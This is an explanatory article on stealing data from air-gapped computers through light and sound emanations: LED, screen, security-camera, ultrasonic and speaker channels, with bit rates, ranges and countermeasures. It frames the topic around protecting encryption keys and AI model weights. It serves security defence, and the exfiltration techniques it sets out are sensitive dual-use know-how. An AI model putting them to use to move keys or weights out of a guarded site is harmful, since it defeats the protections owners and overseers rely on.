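# Data theft from air-gapped computers by light, sound and radio, and the security of AI model weights

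## Air gaps, emanations and what a thief would want

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from every outside network, including the internet. No cable or wireless link joins the two sides, so data crosses only when a person carries it. Armed forces use air gaps to protect classified networks, and some stock exchanges, power plants and manufacturers use them too. An air gap prevents the easiest kind of theft, in which an attacker probes a machine over the internet, sometimes for weeks and from another continent.

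A working computer gives off energy in several forms, called emanations. Current in its wires and chips produces radio waves and magnetic fields, its fans and disks make sound, its screen and indicator lamps give off light, and its processor gives off heat. If an emanation varies with the data inside the machine, someone with a suitable sensor can learn about that data without touching the machine. Government laboratories have studied this since the Second World War. Since the 1990s, academic researchers have shown that malicious software (malware) can also send data out of a computer that has no network connection by varying an emanation. Moving stolen data out of a guarded place is called exfiltration.

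The weights of a trained AI model, the numbers it learned in training, are a new kind of target for thieves because anyone who copies them can run the model. Weights fill enormous files, while the encryption keys that protect such files are tiny. What a thief could take across an air gap therefore depends heavily on how many bits per second light, sound or radio emanations can carry, and how far.

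### Why organisations use air gaps

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) requires that two systems separated by an air gap have no physical connection and that data moves between them "only manually, under human control". Its example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk across. This definition is a little looser than the popular picture of a sealed machine, because it allows data to move. People have to bring software updates in and take results out, usually on removable drives, and each transfer takes time.

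Organisations accept that drawback when a leak would be worse. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) lists data they may keep behind air gaps, including medical records, trade secrets, biometric data, government documents and private cryptographic keys. Mordechai Guri works at the Air-Gap Research Lab of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, which has published many of the known methods for getting data out of isolated computers. He notes that no regulation explicitly requires an air gap. Laws on health data, payments and defence require strong protection, and some organisations choose isolation to provide it.

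### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is an emanation that reveals a secret without anyone having altered the machine. For example, a hidden microphone can record the clicks of the keys as someone types a password, and an analyst can work out from the recording which keys were pressed.

A covert channel is a path that malware or hidden hardware deliberately uses to send data, though it was never meant for communication. In one of Guri's examples, malware on an isolated computer encodes a stolen fingerprint record as ultrasound, which people can't hear, and a smartphone several metres away picks it up within seconds.

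Side channels and covert channels differ in practice in who controls the signal. An eavesdropper on a side channel can use only what the machine happens to emit, and the secret may show only faintly or only while the machine is using it. Malware on a covert channel can choose which file to send, make the signal as strong as the hardware allows and repeat it for hours, but someone must first get the malware onto the machine.

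The terminology varies. TEMPEST is the US and NATO codename for spying on emanations and for the standards that protect against it, and the official US definition covers only unintentional emanations. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, had a separate name, TEAPOT, for emanations that an enemy provokes. According to a January 2026 memorandum by the Congressional Research Service, researchers now call many TEMPEST attacks side-channel attacks. Senator Wyden's office (2026) attached the memorandum to a letter asking for a federal investigation of the threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, uses "side channel" more broadly, to include hidden transmitters, in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026).

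### The chain of a theft

Guri divides an attack on an air-gapped network into infiltration, collection and exfiltration. Malware gets in on an infected USB drive, inside tampered hardware or software from a supplier, or with the help of a bribed or deceived employee. Several real pieces of malware have crossed air gaps. Once inside, the malware searches the machine, and any others it can reach, for the data the attacker wants. Finally, it converts the data into bits and varies the behavior of some component to match them, for instance by loading and idling the processor or by blinking a lamp.

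The chain also needs a receiver within range, such as an employee's phone, an infected internet-connected computer on the next desk, or a purpose-built antenna or camera outside the building. The receiver records the variation, recovers the bits and passes them on over an ordinary network.

An emanation can thus carry data out of a computer but can't let an attacker in. An antenna pointed at an uninfected computer may pick up a side channel, but it can't make the computer transmit a file of the attacker's choice. Researchers have built two-way links, for example between adjacent computers that sense each other's heat, but these need malware on both computers first. Experiments on covert channels therefore tend to begin with the malware already in place. The bit rate they report is the speed of the last step of a theft, assuming all the earlier steps succeeded.

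With no path back in, the attacker usually can't send the malware new orders, so its instructions must be built in, including how to choose which data to send. The attacker may also have a much better way to get data out than any emanation, since the drive that brought the malware in can carry gigabytes back. Covert channels therefore matter most at sites that inspect or forbid outgoing drives but guard less carefully against emissions from their equipment.

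### The secret history and the public one

Armies exploited emanations before electronic computers existed. In the First World War, single-wire field telephones sent their return current through the ground, and the other side drove rods into the earth to pick it up. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* gives this as a commonly quoted example of the rare published cases in which an eavesdropper gained a practical benefit from emanations.

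The American work began with an accidental discovery in 1943. The US Army and Navy were enciphering teletypewriter messages with a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2 mixer, which combined each character of the message with a character of secret key. According to NSA's *TEMPEST*, an internal history from 1972 that the agency declassified in 2007, a researcher noticed during a Bell test of one of these mixers that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the mixer stepped. The researcher found that the spikes revealed the message. The switching inside the machine gave off the text before encryption could protect it, even though the cipher itself had not failed.

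The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers therefore set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road from a Signal Corps cipher centre and about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They recorded for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text the centre had been processing.

Bell then proposed three remedies that are still the basis of protection: shielding, which encloses the source; filtering, which removes stray signals from power and signal lines; and masking, which hides the signal among others. It also built a shielded and filtered mixer, but the enclosure trapped heat and made the machine hard to operate and repair. The Signal Corps turned it down and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centres. The problem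 was then neglected until 1951, when the CIA read plain text from the same model of mixer a quarter of a mile down its signal line. A new rule required each site to control 200 feet in all directions, run at least ten teletypewriters at once, or obtain a waiver. According to NSA, the 200-foot figure was arbitrary. It was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably control, and nobody had evidence that interception was impossible beyond it.

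All the other cipher machines that the analysts tested also radiated, and fixes often fell short. Engineers modified one group of teletypewriters so that all the relays fired together, which produced one spike per character instead of five. The height of the spike still varied with the character, and the analysts could still read it quickly. A sheet of paper between keyboard and microphone was often enough to spoil a sound recording, but soundproofing a room with ordinary acoustic tile made eavesdropping easier, because the tile removed the echoes and left a cleaner signal.

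The term "covert channel" comes from work on programs that share one computer. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough. The program could hide a few bits in the size of the bill it issues, or it could alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that a second program on the same machine notices the changes in speed. Lampson defined covert channels as paths "not intended for information transfer at all", and gave a program's effect on system load as the example. The definition had nothing to do with radio or sound, but it applies to air gaps with little change, because malware can vary the load on the processor to signal to an observer outside the case.

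Lampson also expected that blocking such channels completely could be expensive. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he suggested the cheaper option of putting an upper bound on a channel's capacity. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the secret.

Public discussion of emanations grew sharply in 1985, when Wim van Eck, of the Dutch postal and telephone company's laboratories, showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that a domestic television could read a computer screen from a distance. Defence specialists had known about the danger for over twenty years, but the general belief was that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could exploit it. The displays of the time drew a picture line by line with an electron beam. To drive the beam, they amplified the video signal to several hundred volts, which made it the strongest part of the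 display's radiation. A television drew its picture in the same way, so it could show the stray signal as an image.

The stray signal lacked the pulses that a broadcast includes to tell a television where each line and picture begins, so the image drifted across the screen. Van Eck supplied the pulses with an add-on circuit that cost about $15.

Van Eck obtained a clear picture at about 50 metres from displays in plastic cases and at about 10 metres from those in metal ones. The paper's larger figures, about 1 kilometre and 200 metres, are estimates that assume a better antenna, a more favourable frequency and helpful reflections. None of the displays exceeded the interference limits then under discussion, so meeting rules on radio interference did not ensure secrecy. In February 1985 van Eck repeated the exercise in London with the BBC, using a van with a ten-metre mast, and *Tomorrow's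 World* broadcast part of the result. Many people watched the van in broad daylight, but nobody asked what it was doing. The Dutch radio authorities had already received complaints from people whose televisions were showing information from a nearby travel agency.

All of this was side-channel work, because van Eck put no software on the computers. Forty years later the equipment is cheaper, and the Congressional Research Service memorandum from Senator Wyden's office calls it easy to acquire. The memorandum adds that much less is known about the skill a successful attack needs or how well laboratory demonstrations transfer to real conditions. Ordinary cyberattacks succeed so often that attackers seldom need anything more exotic, though a working air gap is one of the few situations in which they might.

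### How an emanation carries bits

Malware sends bits by changing a property of an emanation that a receiver can measure. This is called modulation, and most covert channels use one of a few simple schemes.

With on-off modulation, a signal such as a lamp's light is present for a fixed interval to mean 1 and absent to mean 0. The receiver has to distinguish a real "off" from an interruption, such as somebody walking through the line of sight. Frequency modulation uses two different tones, such as those a fan makes at two speeds. This avoids some of that trouble because the receiver detects a tone in every interval, and background noise tends to disturb loudness more than pitch. A third scheme varies the time between identical events, with a short gap for 0 and a long one for 1. This suits components that can produce only one kind of event, such as a click or a flash.

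A sender can also pack more than one bit into each interval. Four distinguishable tones, or four levels of brightness, carry two bits per interval, because two bits have four possible combinations. If each interval lasts a tenth of a second, two levels give 10 bit/s and four levels give 20 bit/s. But four levels lie closer together than two, so the same amount of noise causes more errors.

The receiver must also find where each interval starts. Lampson solved this for two programs on one machine with a handshake. The sender sets a flag when a bit is ready, the receiver reads the bit and sets its own flag, and both clear their flags before the next bit. An air gap usually rules this out because the receiver can't signal back. Instead, the sender can open with a fixed pattern that the receiver is programmed to search for and uses to measure the pace of the bits that follow. The two clocks also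 drift apart. If they differ by one part in a thousand, they are half a bit apart after 500 bits, so malware tends to split a message into short packets and start each with the pattern.

The missing return path also affects error correction. A phone listening to a fan cannot request a fresh copy of damaged data, as a web browser's connection can, so the sender has to build in redundancy beforehand. The simplest method is to send every bit three times and have the receiver take the majority value. If noise flips one bit in ten, the majority is wrong only about 2.8% of the time, but transmission takes three times as long. Better codes need less redundancy, but useful data still arrives more slowly than the component sends raw bits.

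### The Shannon–Hartley formula

Redundancy costs speed, and noise forces redundancy, so there should be some best possible rate for a given amount of noise. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a result of information theory from the 1940s, supplies it:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

- C is the capacity, the highest bit rate at which data can get through with as few errors as one likes.
- B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the range of frequencies that the signal occupies.
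- S is the power of the signal where the receiver picks it up.
- N is the power of the noise in the same range of frequencies.

S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. Engineers often give it in decibels (dB), where 0 dB is a ratio of 1 and every further 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten.

If a channel has 10 kHz of bandwidth and the signal and noise are equally strong, S/N is 1, the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, and the capacity is 10 kbit/s. If the signal is a hundred times stronger than the noise (20 dB), the logarithm of 101 is about 6.66, and the capacity is about 67 kbit/s. A hundredfold increase in signal power therefore increases the speed less than sevenfold. Doubling the bandwidth at the same signal-to-noise ratio doubles the speed.

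This is why slow physical effects make slow channels. B depends on how quickly the sender can change the signal, so it is very small for a component that responds slowly. If an effect such as the temperature of a case or the speed of a heavy fan can vary only within a band 1 Hz wide, its capacity at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 is 6.7 bit/s. To reach the 67 kbit/s of the earlier example through signal strength alone, it would need a power ratio with about 20,000 digits. MIRI leaves magnetic and thermal channels out of its proposed defences for AI data centres because their low frequencies limit their bit rates. However, the lowest-frequency signals can pass through metal enclosures that stop ordinary radio.

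Strictly, the limit on data rate depends on the width of the band, not its frequency. But a signal confined to the range between zero and 50 Hz can't be more than 50 Hz wide, while one near a gigahertz can be many megahertz wide.

Distance reduces capacity by reducing the signal power S. In open space, the power of a signal that spreads evenly in all directions falls with the square of the distance, so ten times the distance leaves a hundredth of the power. If the 10 kHz channel has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 at one metre and the noise is the same everywhere, the capacities are as follows.

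| Distance | S/N | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100 | 67 kbit/s |
| 10 m | 1 | 10 kbit/s |
| 100 m | 0.01 | 0.14 kbit/s |

The first tenfold increase in distance cuts the speed by a factor of less than seven, and the second cuts it by a factor of about seventy. Once the signal is well below the noise, capacity falls almost in proportion to power, and each doubling of the distance cuts the speed to about a quarter. Walls also reduce capacity by absorbing power. A reader can therefore learn very little about a channel from its bit rate or its distance alone.

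A channel's capacity stays above zero as long as any signal arrives, which agrees with Lampson's remark that suitable coding can get information through however small the effect. A very wide band can make up for a very weak signal. MIRI calculates that limiting a channel 1 GHz wide to 1 kbit/s requires a signal about 62 dB below the noise, or roughly 1.4 million times weaker.

In its simple form, the formula assumes random noise spread evenly over the band, and it gives a ceiling that real equipment doesn't reach. Experimental results tend to underestimate the limit. A research group that gets 100 bit/s out of a fan or a lamp has shown that this rate is possible with its receiver and its code, but a better-funded attacker might do better with a larger antenna or a more sensitive camera. The true limit for a channel generally lies between the published rate and the calculated one, and the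 gap can be wide.

### Keys and weights

An encryption key is a number used to scramble and unscramble data. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the US government's standard cipher, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, as Shirey records. Even the longest would fit in a text message. A thief doesn't need a perfect copy. If noise has flipped one bit of a 256-bit key, there are only 256 candidates to try. Two flipped bits leave 32,640, which a laptop can test in a moment against a piece of the encrypted data.

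Model weights are much larger than encryption keys. A model with 70 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 560 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. That is about two billion times the size of a 256-bit key, and the model is not especially large. MIRI calculates that transmitting such a file at 5 kbit/s would take more than three years.

MIRI concludes from this that a data centre could tolerate a covert leak of a few kilobits per second, which would make the defences far cheaper. MIRI was considering how to police international agreements on AI, where the adversary is the data centre's own operator and the concern is large, sustained flows of data. A developer guarding against theft also has to protect keys, and a leak of 5 kbit/s is enough to send a 256-bit key in about a twentieth of a second.

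The two targets are also connected. A developer that encrypts its weights in storage still has to decrypt them to use them, so the key, or something that can unlock it, must be accessible to the machines that run the model. A stolen key is useless without the encrypted file, but a thief who already has that file, perhaps from a copied backup or a stolen drive, needs to move only the 256 bits of the key across the air gap instead of the 560 billion bits of the weights.

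## Light: indicator LEDs, screens and infrared cameras

Most computers and network devices have small status lights, nearly all of which are light-emitting diodes (LEDs). Loughry and Umphress (2002) point out in *Information Leakage from Optical Emanations* that an LED responds to a change in voltage within tens of nanoseconds. A type of LED very similar to the ordinary indicator carries data through optical fibre at more than 100 Mbit/s.

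*BRIGHTNESS* (Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici, 2020) reports that people stop noticing flicker somewhere between 10 and 60 cycles a second, depending on brightness, colour and surroundings. Above that speed, a blinking lamp looks steadily lit but dimmer, so malware that switches a light fast enough can send data without the person at the desk noticing.

Software often can't control an indicator light directly, so malware has to operate the component whose activity the light shows. In *LED-it-GO*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) used the hard-drive light, which comes on whenever the drive reads or writes. Their program read from the drive to turn the light on and paused to turn it off. A large read kept the light on for more than half a second and a tiny one for 0.18 milliseconds, and the light could blink up to 5,800 times a second.

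A long run of 1s would still make the lamp look brighter than a long run of 0s. Manchester encoding avoids this by sending each bit as a pair, on-off for one value and off-on for the other. The light is then on exactly half the time whatever the message, but the data moves at half the speed.

### The frame-rate limit

A video camera takes a fixed number of frames a second, and each frame records only how much light arrived while it was being exposed. If the lamp blinks several times during one frame, the frame shows an average and the bits are lost. The camera also runs out of step with the malware, so a frame can straddle two bits. If each bit lasts for two frames, at least one frame falls wholly inside it. Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL-ALT-LED*, give the resulting limit as

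R = N · F / 2

where R is the bit rate, N is the number of lights that the camera can tell apart and F is the number of frames per second. Some cameras needed three frames per bit, which lowers the rate by a third. For a single light the limits are as follows, with the time for a 256-bit key sent once and without error correction.

| Frames per second | Two frames per bit | Three frames per bit | 256-bit key at the faster rate |
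|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 bit/s | 10 bit/s | 17 s |
| 60 | 30 bit/s | 20 bit/s | 8.5 s |
| 120 | 60 bit/s | 40 bit/s | 4.3 s |
| 240 | 120 bit/s | 80 bit/s | 2.1 s |

A signal at these rates is hard to hide. At 15 bit/s, a message of alternating 1s and 0s makes the light blink 7.5 times a second, which anybody can see. A light that blinks too fast for the eye is usually too fast for an ordinary camera as well. If the receiver is a phone or a hacked security camera, the malware therefore depends on people expecting the light to blink. Drive and network lights normally do, but a flickering Caps Lock light looks odd.

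Many cameras can sample a light faster than their frame rate because they expose each frame one row at a time. If the light fills the frame, every row gives a separate reading. Researchers have used this to recover cryptographic keys from video of a power LED.

A light sensor avoids the limit. The usual kind is a photodiode, a semiconductor that turns light into current, and the equipment in *LED-it-GO* could take 200,000 readings a second from one. But a photodiode measures only the total light that reaches it, so it can't separate one lamp from its neighbours. It also needs custom electronics and careful aim. A lens or telescope in front of it gathers more light from the target and less from everything else.

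### Modem lights that repeated the data

Loughry and Umphress used such a sensor to study side channels. They examined 164 lights on 39 devices and sorted them by how much they reveal. A power light reveals at most one bit, and a disk light shows that the machine is busy. On 14 of the devices, mainly modems and other serial-line equipment, a light switched on and off with the data, because the designers had in effect connected a fast LED to the data line. People saw a flicker, but a sensor could read every bit on the line.

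For the range tests, Loughry and Umphress put the sensor behind a red filter and a lens 100 mm wide, and placed modems running at up to 19.2 kbit/s between 5 and 38 metres away. The match between light and data weakened with distance, but they report that they could read data from at least 20 metres. They didn't measure error rates in these tests. They also recovered error-free data at 56 kbit/s, at an unstated distance. Their larger figures, several hundred metres and about 10 Mbit/s, are estimates based on the properties of the LED and the detector.

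Lamps interfered more than sunlight. Sunlight is steady, so a filter removes it easily. Lamps on American mains power flicker at 120 Hz, and most common data rates were multiples of that frequency.

The researchers' most worrying example was the InfoLock 2811, an encryption unit of a type that banks used to protect wire transfers and cash-machine traffic. The circuit diagram in its manual showed the data lights on the unencrypted side, where they would display the plain text. The researchers inferred this from the diagram and did not test a unit. Bell's researcher found the same kind of failure in the 131-B2 mixer in 1943.

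None of the local-network cards leaked content, probably because their circuits stretched each flash to several milliseconds so that people could see it. Loughry and Umphress recommend stretching the flashes on modems too, because an eavesdropper can't reconstruct the bits if every flash lasts more than one and a half times as long as a bit. This blocks the side channel, but malware could still create a covert channel by varying how busy the device is.

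An appendix describes a covert channel that uses the Caps Lock, Num Lock and Scroll Lock lights, which software controls. Ordinary keyboards sent 150 bit/s through one light and about 450 bit/s through all three. Rewiring a keyboard so that its Scroll Lock light followed the keyboard's data line raised the speed to 10 kbit/s, but an attacker would need physical access to the keyboard to do this.

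### Drives, switches, keyboards and network cards

Between 2017 and 2022, Guri's laboratory tried most of the other lights on a typical machine. The hard-drive light could send up to 4,000 bit/s to a light sensor, enough to transmit a 4,096-bit key in about a second. This was the fastest optical channel the group knew of in 2017. Cameras received 15 to 120 bit/s from the same light. The group published sensor readings from three to five metres away in daylight. At night they could also detect the signal from outside the building, 20 metres away, but they give no bit rate for that distance.

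Guri and colleagues describe the hard-drive malware as an ordinary program that needs no special component in the operating system. But the prototype read the disk directly and switched off the system's caching, both of which normally require administrator rights on a standard Linux computer. On a busy machine, other programs' reads and writes would add noise.

A network switch has a row of lights, commonly two for each port. To control them, an attacker must either alter the firmware (the device's built-in software) or break in over the local network and run a script on the device. The script is lost when the device restarts. Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017), in *xLED*, tested this on three home Wi-Fi routers, which they acknowledge are not what an air-gapped network would use. A single light could switch fast enough to send about 1,400 bit/s on one model and 3,500 bit/s on another. With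 seven lights, the sensor could distinguish eight levels of brightness, so each level encoded three bits, giving about 10 kbit/s. However, the sample transmissions in the paper are only 32 bits long, with an error rate below 5%, which is weak evidence that the method could send whole files.

Stealing data through keyboard lights requires the least access, because an ordinary program can switch them. *CTRL-ALT-LED* tested four unmodified USB keyboards. A phone received 30 bit/s with at most 1% errors from up to 9.5 metres away, or 6.5 metres for the model with the dimmest lights. For a light sensor, the measurements support about 1,250 bit/s from one light and 2,000 to 3,570 bit/s from three blinking together, which is below the headline figure of 3,000 bit/s per light.

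Error rates at the higher speeds ranged from about 1% to 8%. A rate of 3% would corrupt about eight bits of a 256-bit key, far too many to correct by trying every combination on a laptop. Sending every bit three times would leave fewer than one wrong bit on average, if the errors are independent. At 1,666 bit/s, one of the measured speeds, sending the key three times would take less than half a second.

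Network cards have lights too, and they are on servers, printers and surveillance cameras as well as desktop computers. Guri (2022), in *ETHERLED*, compared three ways of controlling them:

- Changing the speed of the network link changes the colour of its light. This requires administrator rights and gives 1 bit/s.
- Turning the connection on and off, or using the function that blinks a card's light so that a technician can find it, gives 2 bit/s.
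- Controlling the light directly through the card's firmware or its driver, the software that connects it to the operating system, gives 100 bit/s. The method differs from card to card and manufacturers mostly leave it undocumented.

The distances were 10 metres for a webcam, 30 metres for a phone or a good surveillance camera, 50 metres for a sports camera, and 100 metres or more for a telescope. Not every camera can receive the top speed of 100 bit/s, because the paper's rule of three frames per bit means that speed requires 300 frames a second. The surveillance camera that worked at 30 metres records only 30 frames a second, which limits it to 10 bit/s.

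| Light | What the malware needs | Rate to a camera | Rate to a light sensor | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drive (LED-it-GO) | A program on the computer; the prototype's disk access normally needs administrator rights | 15–120 bit/s | Up to 4,000 bit/s | 3–5 m (sensor) |
| Router or switch (xLED) | Altered firmware, or a script on the device | 15–120 bit/s per light | About 1,400–3,500 bit/s per light | Not given |
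| Keyboard (CTRL-ALT-LED) | An ordinary program | 15–45 bit/s for one light, up to 130 for three | About 1,250 bit/s for one light | Up to 9.5 m (phone at 30 bit/s) |
| Network card (ETHERLED) | System network controls, some needing administrator rights | 1–2 bit/s | Not given | 10–50 m |
| Network card (ETHERLED) | A driver or altered firmware | Up to 100 bit/s, with a fast enough camera | Not given | Not given at this rate |

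### Security cameras as transmitters and receivers

Many security cameras have infrared lamps for seeing in the dark. The lamps emit light at about 850 nanometres, which people can't see but most cameras can. In *aIR-Jumper* (Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici, 2017), malware on a computer changed the intensity of a camera's lamps through the camera's ordinary settings, and a second camera, standing in for an attacker in the street, recorded the changes.

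The lamps limited the transmission speed because they took about 50 milliseconds to change brightness, which allowed 20 changes a second. Two brightness levels gave 20 bit/s and four gave 40 bit/s, though some of the receiving cameras could receive only 15 and 30 bit/s respectively. The security camera's own picture hardly changed, because the camera automatically evens out brightness.

The same equipment can also carry data from an attacker to the malware, which an air gap normally prevents. The attacker points infrared lamps at the security camera from outside, and the malware detects their flashes in the video. One lamp delivers 15 bit/s to a camera running at 30 frames a second, and eight lamps that are distinguishable in the video deliver 120 bit/s. This channel can't cause the first infection, because malware must already be monitoring the video.

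Loughry (2019), in “Oops! Had the silly thing in reverse”, reports that the LEDs on a computer's front panel are another feasible way in if the attacker has already compromised the target.

The ranges for aIR-Jumper are less certain than the data rates. The outbound range of about 160 metres comes from a calculation, and the claim that commands could be sent in from kilometres away rests on other research into LEDs and cameras. An attacker without a direct view can use light reflected off the ground or a wall. The reflected signal falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance cuts its power to a sixteenth. Guri and colleagues put the limit for reflected light at about 30 metres.

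The malware also has to reach the cameras over the internal network and get into them with a password or by exploiting a flaw. A site can remove that route by keeping its cameras on a separate network from its sensitive computers.

### Faint changes on a screen

A screen is a much larger light source than an LED, but people look straight at it and might notice a signal. The malware in *BRIGHTNESS* was a device driver that changed the red part of every pixel by at most 3%. A security camera and a webcam received 5 to 10 bit/s without errors at distances of one to nine metres, and the room was too small to test further. A phone received only 1 bit/s, at up to 1.5 metres.

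The signal's contrast is too low for a person to notice, even though changes at 5 or 10 bit/s are slow enough to see. A computer can detect the changes by adding up the light from the whole screen in each frame. The user can therefore keep working during the transmission. Measurements at several distances confirmed that the signal falls with the square of the distance.

The same laboratory has also hidden a QR code in a screen's image, too faint for people to see but recoverable by software from a photograph. Malware can also display pixel patterns that make the video cable emit a radio signal, which an attacker can receive without a view of the screen.

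### Who can see the light

The main weakness of all these channels is that they need line of sight. A sheet of cardboard stops light, while radio and some magnetic fields pass through walls. Reflections help the attacker a little. Loughry and Umphress suggested that an eavesdropper might separate the mixed light of many LEDs leaking around a door, but they tested the idea only in a simulation of ten signals with unrealistically little noise.

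The usual reply is that sight lines are easier to find than one might expect. Loughry and Umphress noticed many equipment racks with visible LEDs through the lit windows of office towers in the evening. An attacker could watch them through a telescope from another building. *LED-it-GO* proposes a drone outside the window, but only for small amounts of data, such as encryption keys. At 15 bit/s, the drone would have to keep the LED in view for 17 seconds to collect a 256-bit key, which is no great obstacle.

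The attacker may also be able to use a camera already in the room. *Exfiltration of Data from Air-gapped Networks via Unmodulated LED Status Indicators* (2017) presents a prototype that sends data from a keyboard light to a network camera. In March 2021 hackers gained access to about 150,000 cameras in hospitals, schools, police departments and companies, which Guri cites as evidence that such receivers are available. But those cameras were accessible from outside. If a secure site isolates its cameras as carefully as its computers, an attacker has to cross a second air gap to use the video.

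An employee or visitor could bring in a phone, a smartwatch or camera glasses. But insiders often have simpler ways to steal data. Edward Snowden, for example, reportedly copied classified documents to portable storage, as Guri notes.

Countermeasures against leaks by light are cheap compared with those for radio. Covering an indicator light with black tape or disconnecting it stops the leak, but technicians then lose a quick way of seeing whether a disk or network port works. Covering a security camera's infrared lamps disables its night vision. A windowless room, or opaque film on the windows, blocks the view of telescopes and drones outside but not of cameras inside.

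*LED-it-GO* rates the cost of banning cameras as low, while *CTRL-ALT-LED* calls a ban expensive and not always feasible, partly because security cameras also deter intruders.

Software remedies are weaker. A keyboard driver could hold each light in its current state for a second after every change, a cap on capacity of the kind Lampson proposed. But malware with enough control of the computer can bypass the driver, and even if the cap holds, a light sending 1 bit/s leaks a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes. Random blinking would disturb the signal, but malware may be able to turn the blinking off. A camera that watches for suspicious patterns would raise many false alarms, since drive and network lights blink all day.

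### The lights on a server rack

A server rack has many of the lights used in these experiments: drive lights, network-card lights and usually the lights of at least one switch. Malware on a server can control the drive and network-card lights, but it must compromise the switch separately to control its lights. Racks rarely have a keyboard and screen for each server, so channels that use them matter more in offices and control rooms.

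A 48-port switch with two lights per port has 96 lights. If malware controlled all of them and a camera running at 30 frames a second could resolve each one, the formula would allow 1,440 bit/s. The experiments used at most eight lights, and lights become harder to distinguish as the camera moves away. The smallest detail that a lens can resolve is about 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the lens opening. For green light and an opening of 2 mm, roughly that of a phone camera, this is about 3 mm at 10 metres, so two lights a centimetre apart appear separate. At 50 metres it is 16 mm, so the same two lights blur together.

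Data halls usually have no windows, which rules out telescopes and drones outside the building. The likely receivers are technicians' phones and the security cameras that cover the aisles. A fixed camera is especially suitable because neither it nor the rack moves. Even at 1 bit/s, a month of footage could hold about 2.6 million bits, enough for about 10,000 keys of 256 bits. The attacker would still have to get the recordings out of the building, and a solid cabinet door between the camera and the lights would block the signal.

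## Sound: speakers, fans, disks and power supplies

A cabinet door that hides a blinking light lets some sound through, and a microphone doesn't have to point at its target. Malware can play any sound through a computer's speakers, so the attacker's main difficulty is that people in the room may hear it.

Human hearing stops at about 20 kHz, and most adults hear almost nothing above 18 kHz. Ordinary speakers and microphones still work at these frequencies, though not well. *MOSQUITO* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2018) treats 18 to 24 kHz as usable for covert signals. Advertisers had already used part of this range. Some websites and television advertisements played tones between 18 and 20 kHz that apps on nearby phones picked up.

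### Laptops that relay messages

*On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air* (Hanspach and Goetz, 2014) describes a network of ordinary business laptops connected through their built-in speakers and microphones. The researchers adapted software designed for underwater networks, which use sound because sea water absorbs radio waves. In a corridor about 25 metres long, with two laptops facing each other, they sent about 20 bit/s over 19.7 metres without errors. The signal was slightly below 20 kHz, where a person with keen hearing might notice it. A signal entirely above 20 kHz reached only 8.2 metres, partly because the laptops' audio hardware responds less at higher frequencies.

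Five laptops in an office then formed a mesh, a network in which each machine relays messages for the others. A message of up to 11 characters took about six seconds per hop, or 18 seconds over three hops. A 256-bit key is as long as 32 characters, so it would need three messages and take about 18 seconds to cross a single hop. In one demonstration, malware recorded a user's keystrokes and passed them along the mesh to a machine that emailed them out.

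Relaying extends the range, but every relay must be an infected computer with a speaker and a microphone. The laptops needed a direct path between them, because reflections from walls and doors were not enough to connect them. A person walking between two machines could interrupt the link, and the software then had to resend the message. Speech in the room had little effect, since a filter in the receiver removed the lower frequencies. A software filter that blocked everything above 18 kHz prevented inaudible transmission, though malware with deep enough control of the computer could switch it off.

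Hanspach told Scientific American (*Computers Can Be Hacked Using High-Frequency Sound*) that the risk matters for small, valuable files. According to the article, such a slow signal could also trigger malware already on an isolated computer. In 2013 security researchers claimed to have found malware, known as badBIOS, that communicated between laptops by ultrasound, but others dispute the report.

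Higher speeds are possible over short distances. Wong measured more than 250 bit/s at 2 metres using two ultrasonic tones, and found that four tones could raise this to about 500 bit/s.

A smartwatch can also be the receiver. Its owner wears it all day, perhaps even after leaving a phone in a locker at the door. But the wearer's body obstructs the sound, and the watch's microphone picks up sound better from some directions than others, so reception depends on how the wearer sits and holds their arm.

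### Speakers that work as microphones

Many desktop computers have no microphone, and some secure sites forbid microphones, but a computer may still be able to receive sound through its speakers. A speaker uses an electrical signal to move a diaphragm, and it can also work in reverse as a microphone, producing a signal when sound moves the diaphragm. Many audio chips let software change a socket from an output to an input, so malware can turn plugged-in headphones into a poor microphone.

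Guri and colleagues used this to send data between two computers without microphones. At three metres, one speaker sent 166 bit/s to another with 1% of the bits wrong. Only 32 of every 46 bits were data, and the rest marked the start of each packet or helped detect errors, so 166 bit/s amounts to about 115 bit/s of useful data. Between four and nine metres, they had to slow transmission to 10 bit/s to keep the error rate at 1%. Two pairs of headphones could communicate over about three metres.

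A speaker can pick up sound only if it has no amplifier, because an amplifier passes signals in one direction. Most computer speakers now have one, so they can transmit but can't receive. For this reason, a US TEMPEST guide recommends considering amplifiers on speakers in higher classified areas. Headphones and earphones generally lack amplifiers, so they can still receive.

If both computers have reversible speakers, they can take turns sending and receiving. The receiver can then request a damaged packet again or signal the sender to slow down, which most channels across an air gap don't allow.

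### The audio gap

The simplest defence is to remove the speakers and disable the audio hardware, which security researchers call an audio gap. This must include the small speaker that many motherboards use for warning beeps. *SPECTER* (2026) describes an earlier attack, CASPER, that used one to send inaudible signals.

A computer without any speaker still contains parts that vibrate, and Guri's laboratory has spent years finding ways to control them.

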